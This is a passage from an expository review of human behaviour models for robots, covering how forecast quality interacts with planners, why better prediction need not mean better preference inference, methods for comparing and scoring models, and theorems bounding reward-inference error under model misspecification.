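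A larger test in traffic shows that the value of a good forecast depends on the planner. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined several predictors with two planners for a self-driving car and tested them on 50 difficult scenes from real traffic. The simple planner considers only the most probable path of each road user, while the contingency planner considers several and keeps a fallback plan for each. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect safety, progress and comfort. The table gives the car's at-fault collisions in brackets.

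| Predictor | Prediction error | Score with simple planner | Score with contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 0.746 (12%) | 0.881 (2%) |
| Wayformer (neural network) | 0.87 m | 0.654 (14%) | 0.837 (6%) |
| MTR (neural network) | 0.94 m | 0.697 (12%) | 0.818 (8%) |
| MTR-Mini (neural network) | 0.98 m | 0.697 (16%) | 0.850 (2%) |
| Autobot (neural network) | 1.07 m | 0.585 (14%) | 0.790 (8%) |
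| Simple rules of motion | 1.52 to 2.93 m | 0.697 (18%) | 0.748 (4%) |

With the simple planner, the simple rules of motion tied for the best score among the real predictors but led to the most collisions. They scored lowest with the contingency planner. Changing the planner made more difference than changing the predictor. The simple rules with the contingency planner scored as well as perfect foresight with the simple planner. Among the neural networks, a lower prediction error did not reliably bring a higher score. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher error, but it led to better driving with the contingency planner. The collision figures are less informative because a single scene changes the rate by two percentage points.

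Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the stability of a forecast can matter as much as its accuracy. The path that Autobot predicted as most probable often changed from one moment to the next, and the simple planner changed course each time. Benchmarks that use a single forecast per scene miss this problem. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes a predictor trained by acting on its own forecasts and then correcting itself. Compared with ordinary training, this left its score on single forecasts unchanged but reduced collisions by up to 35% when it replanned frequently.

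In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. The study therefore can't show whether a predictor captures the car's influence on other drivers. That influence decided the result in the merging task.

### Which errors matter

These results fit the argument in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) that researchers should judge a human model by whether the interaction succeeds, meaning that it is safe, gets the task done and satisfies the person. The more that success depends on some aspect of behaviour, the more accurately the robot needs to model it, while a rough model of other aspects is enough.

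For example, a robot making tea with a person does better if it can predict how the person will interpret its movements. A model of the person's arm would add nothing, because people can arrange their own movements around the robot's. But the robot needs a model of the arm when it hands the person a plate.

A simple model of speed and distance may be enough for following another car, but it has to allow for drivers who occasionally react late or brake hard. If this happens in one encounter in 200, a model that never predicts it will be right 99.5% of the time and still leave the robot unprepared for the case most likely to cause a crash. Merging needs a richer model, because drivers signal their intentions, respond to other drivers' signals and keep to their goals over time.

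The criterion helps explain why the evidence seems to conflict. In the merging task, success depended on whether the driver would make room, and only the reward-based model included this from the start. In the cooking game, success depended on which pot or route the partner would use, and people's habits predicted this better than the robot's own habits did. Most pedestrians in the benchmark recordings walked straight, so a richer model could add little.

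Markkula and Dogar caution that a machine-learned model doesn't reveal which aspects of behaviour an interaction depends on. Until researchers know this, they can't tell whether the model is good enough, however low its average error. One method Markkula and Dogar suggest is to ask how far one could simplify a person's behaviour in a similar interaction between two people before the outcome changed. Another is to remove parts of a model and see whether the robot does worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) take the same view in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review of research on how drivers interact. They point out that human drivers interact efficiently although they may predict each other less accurately than a machine could.

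The criterion is hard to apply in advance. Bouzidi and colleagues' results imply that whether a human model is good enough can depend on the planner, even when the road and the other drivers stay the same. A designer who installs a better planner may therefore have to retest the old human model.

### Predicting choices without knowing preferences

The most ambitious black-box models are meant to predict human choices in general. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between two gambles in about 10,000 problems and fitted neural networks to them in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Some networks had to keep the form of an existing theory, such as prospect theory, but could learn its curves from the data. Others could use any information about the two gambles. With enough data, the least constrained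 network predicted choices best.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a large language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

Critics question whether Centaur has learned how people think or only the patterns in their answers. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular answer. A person who understood the order would have followed it, but Centaur often still chose the answers the original participants had chosen.

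A robot cannot work out what to do for someone from predictions of their choices alone, even perfect ones. If it treated predicted choices as preferences, it would fetch cigarettes for a smoker who wants to quit. The least restricted network that Peterson and colleagues trained gives only the probability of each choice. Their networks restricted to the form of prospect theory are more useful here, because they keep the theory's separate curves for value and probability. A robot could keep the value curve and correct for the probability curve, but only if the theory separates value from probability correctly.

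This gap can matter even in a simple shared task like the cooking game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a robot that had trained with a variety of skilled partners, all of whom made onion soup. When a person who disliked onions started a tomato soup, the robot added onions and made it worthless. To prevent this, the paper proposes training the robot with simulated partners who have different preferences, including some that lower the score. The designers then have to decide which preferences people might have, much as they would for a reward-based model.

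## Does a model that predicts people better also infer their preferences better?

Milli and Dragan proved that a better predictor of human behaviour can make a robot's inferences about preferences worse. In their work, a pedagogic robot also did no better with a more accurate predictor of human teachers. Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to infer preferences more accurately because it predicted behaviour more accurately, and Bobu and colleagues began their simulations of LESS with the same hypothesis. That hypothesis seems almost self-evident because a robot bases its conclusions on the probabilities in its human model.

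### Two scores for the same model

Suppose researchers have a set of records, each of which pairs a person's true weights, θᵢ, with what that person did, xᵢ. A human model m gives a probability m(x | θ) to each behaviour under each set of weights. Milli and Dragan define two scores:

predictive likelihood = Π m(xᵢ | θᵢ)

inferential likelihood = Π [m(xᵢ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) ÷ Σ m(xᵢ | θ) p(θ)]

The symbol Π means multiplying over all the records, the sum runs over the candidate values of θ, and p(θ) is the robot's starting belief. The predictive likelihood depends only on how probable the behaviour is under the person's true preferences, while the inferential likelihood also depends on how probable it would be under other preferences.

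Milli and Dragan's counterexample has nine records, two possible preferences and three possible behaviours. Translated to the coffee mug example, three of the records are trips by people who want to protect the laptop and six are trips by people in a hurry. The table shows the routes they took and the probabilities that two models give to each route.

| | Long route | Middle route | Short route |
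|---|---|---|---|
| Trips by people protecting the laptop | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Trips by people in a hurry | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1: protecting the laptop | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1: in a hurry | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2: protecting the laptop | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2: in a hurry | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the nine probabilities gives a predictive likelihood of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for Model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for Model 2. Model 1 therefore predicts the trips better, with a likelihood four times as high.

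For inference, the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each preference. Under both models, a long or short trip reveals the preference with certainty, so only the three middle trips affect the score. Model 1 leaves the robot's belief at 0.5 after each of them, which gives (1/2)³, or 0.125. With Model 2, the robot gives a probability of 1/3 to protecting the laptop and 2/3 to being in a hurry. One middle trip was by someone protecting the laptop and two were by people in a hurry, so the score is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or 0.148. Model 2 is the worse predictor but infers better. (The paper prints this value as (1/3)(2/3)³, which is below 0.125 and would undo the result. Its own data contain only two such trips by people in a hurry, so 4/27 is correct and the claim holds.)

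### When the two scores can disagree

Model 1's probabilities exactly match how often each group took each route. But the robot's starting belief is wrong, because it gives the two preferences equal weight although people in a hurry made six of the nine trips. Model 2 exaggerates how often people in a hurry take the middle route, and this error happens to cancel the error in the starting belief. If the robot instead starts with a belief of 2/3 that the person is in a hurry, the better predictor also infers preferences better: Model 1 scores 4/27, or 0.148, and Model 2 scores 16/125, or 0.128.

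This is an instance of a general result. Let p(θ | x) be the belief that a robot would reach after seeing behaviour x if it had the true human model and the right starting belief, and let q(θ | x) be the belief it reaches with some other model. Among all the occasions on which people do x, a share p(θ | x) of them have the preferences θ. The average difference between the two models' log probabilities for the true preferences is therefore

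Σ p(θ | x) log [q(θ | x) ÷ p(θ | x)] ≤ Σ p(θ | x) × [q(θ | x) ÷ p(θ | x) − 1] ≤ 0

The first step holds because log t is never greater than t − 1. The second holds because the probabilities in each set of beliefs add up to one. So no model gives the true reward a higher log probability, on average, than the true model does. The same argument, applied to behaviour instead of preferences, shows that no model predicts better than the true one.

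Suppose the robot has the right starting belief and that, on average, model A predicts better than model B but infers worse. A cannot be the true model, because the true model would infer at least as well as B, and B cannot be either, because the true model would predict at least as well as A. The two scores can therefore disagree only when both models are wrong. Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, so this result does not rule out disagreement in practice.

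The rules of probability also show where the disagreement comes from. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to behaviour x when it does not know the person's preferences. Then

log m(x | θ) = log m(θ | x) + log m(x) − log p(θ)

The left side is the predictive score for one record, and the first term on the right is the inferential score. The last term is the same for every model. The remaining term, log m(x), measures how well the model forecasts people in general. A model can raise its predictive score through this term alone, by learning people's habits that are unrelated to what they want.

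For example, suppose that half of all people want to protect the laptop and half are in a hurry. People protecting the laptop take the long route 80% of the time, and people in a hurry take it 20% of the time. Both groups carry the mug in their right hand 90% of the time. One model has the right figure for hands but predicts that people protecting the laptop take the long route 60% of the time and people in a hurry take it 40% of the time. Another model has the right figures for routes but predicts that people use each hand half the time.

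| Model | Typical probability given to what the person did | Typical probability given to the true preference |
|---|---|---|
| Right about hands, wrong about routes | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Right about routes, wrong about hands | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Right about both | 0.44 | 0.61 |

("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which corresponds to averaging the logarithms.)

The model that accounts for hands predicts better, but the robot can learn about preferences only from the routes. A neural network trained on recordings will learn both kinds of pattern, and its predictive score does not show which kind it has learned. Milli and Dragan's mixture model may have improved in a similar way, by giving more reasonable probabilities to movements that revealed little about which tiles were safe.

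Better prediction does help when it concerns the link between preferences and behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied people's comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The usual model applies the Boltzmann formula to the reward collected during each clip. Their alternative applies it to how much reward each clip gives up compared with the best possible play:

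loss = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

V is the highest total reward a person can collect from a state onwards. Suppose a traveller starts ten steps from a goal, and each step gives −1 point until the traveller reaches it. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips collect −2 points, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. V is −10 at the start, −8 after two steps towards the goal and −12 after two steps away. The loss is therefore −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the clip towards the goal and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the clip away from it. With β at 1, the alternative model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the clip towards the goal.

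Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons in a grid world with a known reward function. Their model predicted the comparisons better than the usual model did, and the reward functions it inferred also led to better behaviour under the known reward. Both improved because the usual model was wrong about what people were judging. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good play, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks.

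The theorem also explains why the true model tends to do better in simulations that include it, as happened with both models in the simulations of LESS. Because the theorem is about averages, the true model can still do worse for a particular reward function, as LESS did for one of the eight.

When the robot has the true model, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the behaviour. *Human irrationality* uses a standard identity to make this precise:

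average log loss = H(θ) − I(θ; ξ)

H(θ) is the robot's initial uncertainty about the person's preferences, and I(θ; ξ), the mutual information, is how much the behaviour reveals about them on average. With 64 equally likely reward functions, H(θ) is 4.16 nats. If the behaviour reveals 3 nats, even a perfect human model leaves a loss of 1.16. A high loss therefore doesn't by itself show that the human model is bad.

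The theorem does not guarantee that inference improves each time the model gets closer to the truth. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask when such a guarantee is possible.

### What different comparisons favour

Most methods for comparing human models score how well they predict behaviour, but the methods differ in how they treat flexible models. A model with more parameters can always fit the data at least as well as a restricted version of itself, because the restricted version is a special case of it. Part of its better fit may come from chance patterns in the data that will not recur.

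Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, dealt with this problem in a large comparison of models of strategic thinking. They combined ten earlier experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 recorded choices, and measured held-out likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to data it was not fitted to. They used cross-validation to make the most of the data:

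1. They divided the games at random into ten groups.
2. They fitted each model to nine groups and scored its predictions for the tenth.
3. They repeated this until each group had served once as the test.
4. They repeated the whole procedure with ten different random divisions and averaged the scores.

They kept all the choices from a game in the same group, so a model had to predict games it had never seen. If they had split up the choices within each game, a model could have scored well by memorising how people play that game. This precaution mattered because the models' ranking on the training data matched their ranking on the test data only 45% of the time, and one model fell from fifth place to fourteenth.

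Cross-validation requires fitting each model many times. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) need only one fit, because they subtract a penalty for each parameter instead. With k parameters, n observations and a best-fitting likelihood L,

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

and lower is better. An extra parameter has to raise log L by more than 1 to improve the AIC. With 13,863 observations, it has to raise log L by more than 4.8 to improve the BIC, so the BIC favours simpler models in large datasets. Wright and Leyton-Brown preferred cross-validation partly because the guarantees behind both criteria hold only as the amount of data grows without limit. Counting parameters also ignores what the parameters do, and some give a model far more flexibility than others.

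A Bayes factor accounts for this by averaging each model's fit over all possible parameter values, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. Suppose someone takes the better of two routes on 7 of 10 trips, and the routes differ in reward by 1. A Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1 gives each good choice a probability of 0.73. A more flexible model allows any probability from 0 to 1, with all values equally plausible beforehand. At its best setting, 0.70, the flexible model fits slightly better. But most of its other settings fit badly, so on average it gives the ten trips only about a third of the probability that the fixed model does, a Bayes factor of 2.9 in favour of the fixed model. The usual objection to this method is that the result depends on which settings the researchers considered plausible beforehand.

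Goodness-of-fit tests check whether the data would be surprising if a model were exactly right, and the result depends heavily on the sample size. The online study of LESS had 37 people in its test group, and the chi-square statistic for LESS was 0.72, too low to reject the model. If 370 people had made choices in the same proportions, the statistic would have been 7.2, and the test would have rejected LESS as well as the Boltzmann model. With a large enough sample, the test will reject any model that is slightly wrong. An equivalence test avoids this problem because more data make it easier to establish that a good model is close to the truth, but the researcher has to decide how close is close enough.

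Researchers can also simulate data from a model with known parameters and check whether their method recovers them. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this for a model with five parameters. For each parameter, the true value fell within the estimated 95% range in at least 93 of 100 repetitions. This is the check most similar to inferring a reward function, and a robot's designers can run it on θ. It shows that the estimates are reliable if people behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't test that assumption.

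The choice of score also matters. Wright and Leyton-Brown considered likelihood the most suitable score in 2013, but they changed their minds in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (2023), written with Greg d'Eon and Sophie Greenwood. They point out that the textbook argument for likelihood assumes that one of the candidate models is true, which simple, interpretable models rarely are. They argue that a score should therefore rank imperfect models sensibly too. If one model's predicted probabilities are at least as close to the truth for every option, and closer for some, it should get the better score. They also want a perfect prediction to score zero. Likelihood fails this requirement because even a perfect forecast of a 50–50 choice has a negative log likelihood of 0.69 per choice.

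The squared error between predicted and observed proportions was the only commonly used score that met all the conditions set by d'Eon and colleagues. In the online study, this error is about 0.010 for LESS and 0.060 for the Boltzmann model. To judge a whole family of models, d'Eon and colleagues recommend combining such a score with a measure called completeness, which is 0% for a simple baseline and 100% for the best achievable prediction. If a simple model had a completeness of 95%, a richer one could improve on its predictions only slightly.

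However, squared error is a poor way to judge a model that a robot will use to infer preferences. Suppose people take an unusual route 5% of the time whatever they want, but a model gives it a probability of 0.1% under hypothesis A and 5% under hypothesis B. With two routes to choose from, the squared error under A is only 0.005. But when someone takes the unusual route, the robot's belief in B rises from 0.5 to 0.98, although it should not change at all. Bayes' rule depends on the ratio between probabilities, so small errors about rare behaviour can make the robot's inferences badly wrong.

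### Fit against simplicity

Wright and Leyton-Brown plotted each model's held-out score against its number of parameters, showing how much extra parameters improve prediction. A model is efficient if no other model predicts better with the same number of parameters or fewer.

All the models in the plot combine Boltzmann noise with a limit on how many steps ahead people reason about their opponent. People who take no steps choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown started with quantal level-k, a five-parameter model from 1994, and varied its assumptions to produce the others. In quantal level-k, people take up to two steps and respond to an opponent who takes one step fewer. In the table, a score of 110 means the model gave the held-out choices 10¹¹⁰ times the probability that random guessing would.

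| Model | Parameters | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| People take at most one step | 2 | 87.4 |
| Poisson-QCH | 2 | 110.5 |
| Quantal level-k (1994) | 5 | 108.7 |
| Up to four steps, responding to a mix of opponents | 5 | 110.9 |
| Up to three steps, responding to a mix of opponents, with noise that varies by step | 6 | 111.3 |
| Up to three steps, with possibly mistaken beliefs about others' noise | 7 | 113.5 |
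| The most flexible model | 10 | 113.0 |

Poisson-QCH has two parameters, one for noise and one for the average number of steps. It assumes that people respond to the mix of opponents who take fewer steps than they do. It gave the held-out choices about 66 times the probability that the 1994 model did, with three fewer parameters. The model that allows only one step also has two parameters but did far worse than either, so a well-chosen assumption mattered more than the number of parameters.

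The seven-parameter model beat Poisson-QCH, the simplest good model, by a factor of about 1,000, but its score varied much more between random divisions of the data. The most flexible model, with ten parameters, did no better than the one with seven. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommended Poisson-QCH because it is steady and easy to interpret, but someone who wanted only the best average prediction could reasonably choose the seven-parameter model.

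Their analysis also suggests that a model can predict well even when its parameters don't mean what they appear to mean. In the fitted 1994 model, people who take one step have a β of 0.16, but people who take two steps believe this β is only 0.05. Taken literally, this means that people greatly underestimate how carefully others choose. Wright and Leyton-Brown thought this might be true, but also suggested that the low value made up for something missing from the model. People who take two steps may be responding to a mixture of careful and random opponents, which looks much like responding to one very careless opponent. A robot's θ is also fitted to behaviour, so it can be distorted in the same way while the predictions remain good.

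### Scoring the inference directly

If researchers know the true reward function, they can score the robot's conclusions instead of its predictions. They can do this in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Suppose a person would accept a detour of up to 4 metres to keep a mug away from a laptop, so their reward function adds 4 for avoiding the laptop and subtracts 1 for each extra metre. Two robots, P and Q, consider values of 1, 4 and 5 for avoiding the laptop, and reach different beliefs. Each robot later decides on its own whether to take a detour, and takes it if its expected value is positive.

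| Score | Robot P | Robot Q |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in 1, 4 and 5 | 0.02, 0.38, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.03 |
| Probability of the true reward | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Best guess | 5 (wrong) | 4 (right) |
| Log loss | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Similarity of the best guess to the true weights | 0.999 | 1 |
| Reward lost when the detour is 3 metres | 0 | 1 |
| Reward lost when the detour is 4.5 metres | 0.5 | 0 |

Robot Q does better on the first four scores but makes the wrong decision about the 3-metre detour. It gives a lot of probability to a value of 1, which is far from the true value, whereas Robot P favours a wrong value close to the true one. Neither the probability of the true reward nor log loss depends on how far the wrong candidates are from the true value.

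The probability a robot assigns to the true reward is an easy measure to understand, but on average it favours overconfidence. If the evidence supports hypothesis A with a probability of 0.7, a robot that reports 0.7 gives the truth an average probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A robot that assigns A a probability of 1 averages 0.7. Log loss removes this incentive because the second robot's loss is infinite whenever A is false, but a few confident mistakes can dominate the average loss.

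Best-guess match ignores confidence. In the example with hands and routes, all three models lead to the same best guess, which is right 80% of the time, although their beliefs differ. This measure is good enough for a robot that will act on its best guess. For a robot that has to decide whether to ask the person a question, confidence also matters, so log loss is more relevant.

Similarity of weights is usually measured as the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. This ignores the overall size of the weights, which is sensible because only their product with β can be inferred from behaviour. But it treats all features alike, even if one of them hardly affects what the robot will do. The score can also change with the units, because measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres changes its weight by a factor of 100.

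Regret is the measure closest to what the person cares about, but which robot does better on it depends on where the robots act. In the last two rows of the table, Robot P makes the right decision when the detour is 3 metres, and Robot Q does when it is 4.5 metres. Testing a robot where it learned may also miss errors that will matter elsewhere. The most useful test for a robot that will work in many homes is therefore its average regret over a varied set of new situations.

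If a robot has the true human model and the right starting belief, no other model can make its best guess match the true reward more often. No other model can give it lower average regret either, if it maximises expected reward. However, an overconfident wrong model can assign a higher average probability to the true reward.

Researchers could try to avoid this problem by fitting human models to maximise the inferential likelihood. Milli and Dragan note that this is much harder to optimise than predictive accuracy because it involves a sum over all candidate reward functions. It also requires records of people whose true preferences the researchers already know.

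### Where a known reward can come from

Asking people what they want is not enough to check whether a robot has inferred their preferences correctly. As *Human irrationality* explains, people's descriptions of their preferences may be biased too, so researchers need a model of human behaviour to interpret them. If that model is wrong, researchers may judge the robot against the wrong preferences and never notice. They have found several partial substitutes for knowing people's true preferences.

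The most common method is to simulate people. Simulations can establish how much harm a given mismatch would do, or how much a given kind of behaviour could reveal, but not how common the mismatch is.

Another substitute is to pay people according to a known rule, as in the grid of coloured tiles that Milli and Dragan used, where each point was worth two cents. The researchers can then observe real behaviour and check whether a robot recovers the rule. But people may care about things besides the payment. Someone might step on a dangerous tile, which costs four cents, in order to finish sooner. A robot that inferred that this person values their time would be right, but its answer would be marked wrong because the payment rule doesn't include time.

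Even the size of the payment can be uncertain. In several of the experiments that Wright and Leyton-Brown combined, each point gave a 1% chance of winning a cash prize. In another, a point was worth 40 cents, but the experimenters paid for only one of the 18 games, chosen at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all payments into average cents per point, which came to about 2.2 cents for that experiment. This assumes that people are indifferent to risk, which many are not. Paid experiments are therefore most convincing when the payments are large compared with anything else people might care about in the task.

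A control trial, like the one in the online study of LESS, can show how well a model predicts the effect of changing the options, even when the reward is unknown. But the trial combines everything that people like or dislike about each path into one number, so it cannot show whether a robot would learn the right weights.

The newest substitute is to study language models instead of people, since researchers can instruct a language model to have particular preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They wrote 23 descriptions of characters who cared to different degrees about money, equality and the environment, and about their own or a partner's earnings. Each description corresponded to a set of numerical weights that the language models did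 not see.

The language models then played three games in which these aims could conflict. In one, two players draw on a shared resource that can run out. Abels and colleagues inferred the weights from the models' choices. They used a Boltzmann formula with added parameters for the models' tendencies to discount the future, plan only one step ahead, repeat the last action and choose at random.

The inferred weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But some were far from the intended values. For characters who were supposed to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The method also barely distinguished an intended weight of 1/3 on money from one of 1/2, with average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

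When an estimate differs from the instruction, either the inference is wrong or the language model did not adopt the preferences it was told to have. Abels and colleagues found that the inferred weights predicted new choices better than the intended ones on all six measures and in every game, even after they refitted the other parameters around the intended weights. This suggests that the differences reflect something systematic in the behaviour, but it does not show that the inferred weights are the language model's real preferences. If the assumed decision process leaves out some habit, the weights can shift to reproduce its effects and so predict better, much as a parameter seems to have done in the 1994 model of strategic thinking. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision-making together is not guaranteed to separate them uniquely.

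Standard questionnaires did not provide a better benchmark. Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 15 sets of one-off choices, most adapted from established tests of people's preferences. Without a character description, the models seemed to give a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in these tests, but almost none in the games. The difference remained in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning alone cannot explain it.

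In the test most informative for a robot's designers, the researchers fitted the model in one game and used it in another without adjustment. The fitted model usually predicted the language model's choices at least as accurately as assuming perfect play with the intended weights. A robot needs a similar ability when it learns in one room and acts in another. But the researchers carried over the decision-making parameters along with the preferences, so a habit that recurs in every game would improve the predictions just as a real preference would. The study also tested only language models. People don't have written descriptions of their preferences, and their mistakes may be quite different from those of a language model playing a part.

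## How much error a wrong model of the person causes

A simple model of the person that is roughly right might be good enough if small errors in the model always led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved two theorems about how these errors are related. One shows that a tiny error in the model can mislead the robot almost completely, and the other limits the error in the inferred reward under a condition that they consider reasonable.

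### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If a person takes action a with probability p(a) and the model gives it probability m(a), the divergence is

D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) ÷ m(a)]

The divergence between the person's behaviour and the model is zero when the two match, and large when the person often does things the model gives a very low probability. If someone takes the long route on 75% of trips and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is 0.006. If the model predicts 10%, it is 1.19. The negative theorem uses the largest divergence over all situations and all possible reward weights, while the positive theorem uses the average over the situations the person gets into, given their true weights.

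The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred and true weights, ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². The robot picks the single set of weights that makes the observed actions most probable, instead of keeping a belief about every candidate. Hong and colleagues chose not to measure regret because someone could always construct a new environment where a small difference in weights had serious consequences.

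### A tiny error that misleads the robot

The negative theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of observations, it constructs a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true weights are far from those the robot infers. The error is about half the distance between the two most different candidates, or more. (The paper gives the squared error as at least half the squared distance. It should be a quarter, since a robot whose estimate lies in the middle of the range cannot be wrong by more than half the range.)

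In the example, a person chooses one action, a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). The action could be putting a mug on a shelf one metre long, where a is the mug's distance in metres from the left end. A person with θ near 0 prefers the left end, and a person with θ near 1 prefers the right end. The robot uses the Boltzmann model and sees the person place the mug once, at 0.99 metres, so it infers that θ is close to 1.

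In fact θ is close to 0, but this person has an odd attachment to one spot around 0.99 metres, which makes them a billion times likelier to use it than the model predicts. If the spot is so narrow that they still use it only once in 1,000 times, the divergence is about 0.02. A narrower spot makes the divergence smaller still, and the robot's mistake stays the same. (The paper puts the action at exactly 1, where the reward is zero for every θ below 1, so the example needs a position just short of the end.)

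Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice. The person's quirk has to coincide exactly with what the robot saw. The spot is narrower than an atom, and 999 out of 1,000 placements would have pointed the robot towards the correct answer. The construction also depends on continuous actions. Someone choosing among five actions takes the most likely one at least a fifth of the time, so a model that gave that action almost no probability would have a large divergence.

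### A limit on the damage

The positive theorem states that, on average over the data the robot might see,

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward weight, to form a dome that bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve therefore cannot have a second peak or a flat stretch. Hong and colleagues explain that once an action becomes less attractive as a weight grows, it must not become more attractive again as the weight grows further.

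With unlimited data, the proof takes three steps:

1. The robot's weights θ̃ are at the top of the dome for the average log probability of the person's actions. Because the dome bends at a rate of at least c, the average at the true weights θ\* is lower by at least (c ÷ 2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².
2. The top of the dome is no higher than the average log probability under the true human model, since no model predicts better than the true one.
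3. At the true weights, the average under the true model exceeds the average under the assumed model by exactly D. The drop in step 1 therefore cannot be larger than D, which gives the bound.

In this version of the proof, only the assumed model has to meet the condition, so a designer can check the condition without knowing how people really behave.

For example, suppose the long route is worth θ more than the short one, β is 1, and the robot considers values of θ between −1.1 and 1.1. The person's true θ is 0.85. The model predicts that they will take the long route 70% of the time, but they take it 75% of the time. The robot therefore infers a θ of 1.10, an error of 0.25. In this range c is 0.19, and the theorem's upper bound on the error is 0.26, which is close to the actual error.

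The bound becomes much looser when the person's choices are almost certain. In this example, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the range of θ the robot considers, where p is the probability that the person takes the long route. If the robot also considers values of θ up to 5, c falls to 0.007, because raising θ beyond 5 hardly changes what the person does.

The condition can also fail in an ordinary planning problem. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. If the alternative is worth 6, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6. The curve then has two peaks, and a small change in the data could move the robot's estimate from one peak to the other.

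### What the theorem guarantees for a short-sighted person

To apply the bound to a particular bias, a designer has to know how large a divergence it causes. For a person with discount factor γ\* and a robot that assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues derive

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| ÷ [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)]

With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 in the robot's model and 0.9 for the person, the right side is 10 × 0.09 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 900. Total future rewards in such a task can differ by at most 200, so the robot's model gives every action a probability of at least e⁻²⁰⁰ ÷ 5. The divergence therefore can't exceed 202, even if the person always takes the least likely action, so a limit of 900 adds no information. For the inequality to guarantee a divergence below 1, the person's discount factor would have to be within about 0.00001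 of the 0.99 the robot assumes.

The actual divergence may be far smaller than 900, but only an experiment or a direct calculation can show that.

### The experiments

Hong and colleagues simulated people in three grids with a distant goal, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava. On 30% of moves, the person slipped in an unintended direction. The goal was worth 3, and the robot had to infer this value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too boldly. Others were short-sighted and preferred the stopping point. In both cases, small divergences between the robot's model and the person's behaviour went with small errors in the inferred value.

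The size of the bias was a less reliable guide to the reward error. In one grid, the same misjudgement about slipping caused a larger error than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more. A designer who wants to know whether a bias matters should therefore look at how much it changes what people do in the task.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was from 10,000 observed moves. One group of simulated players misjudged the effect of the thrusters, and another had not finished learning the game. Again the reward error grew with the divergence. (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead treats the person's learning as part of what the robot should model.)

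Finally, ten people played the game. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human model. The robot's model combined this network with a near-perfect player. As the network's share rose from 0 to 100%, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

The divergence had to fall, because the robot's model was moving in a straight line towards the one that produced the data. The accompanying fall in reward error is more informative, because that error could have fluctuated instead. But the test did not compare a Boltzmann model with a model of a specific bias, or any other simple model with a richer one. A real designer cannot move a model straight towards the true one and has to choose between models that are wrong in different ways. In all these experiments,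 the robot also had only one unknown number to infer.

### A lower ceiling is not a lower error

Hong and colleagues conclude that, under their condition, refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem is weaker than this conclusion because it only gives an upper bound on the error, and the error itself does not necessarily fall when the bound does.

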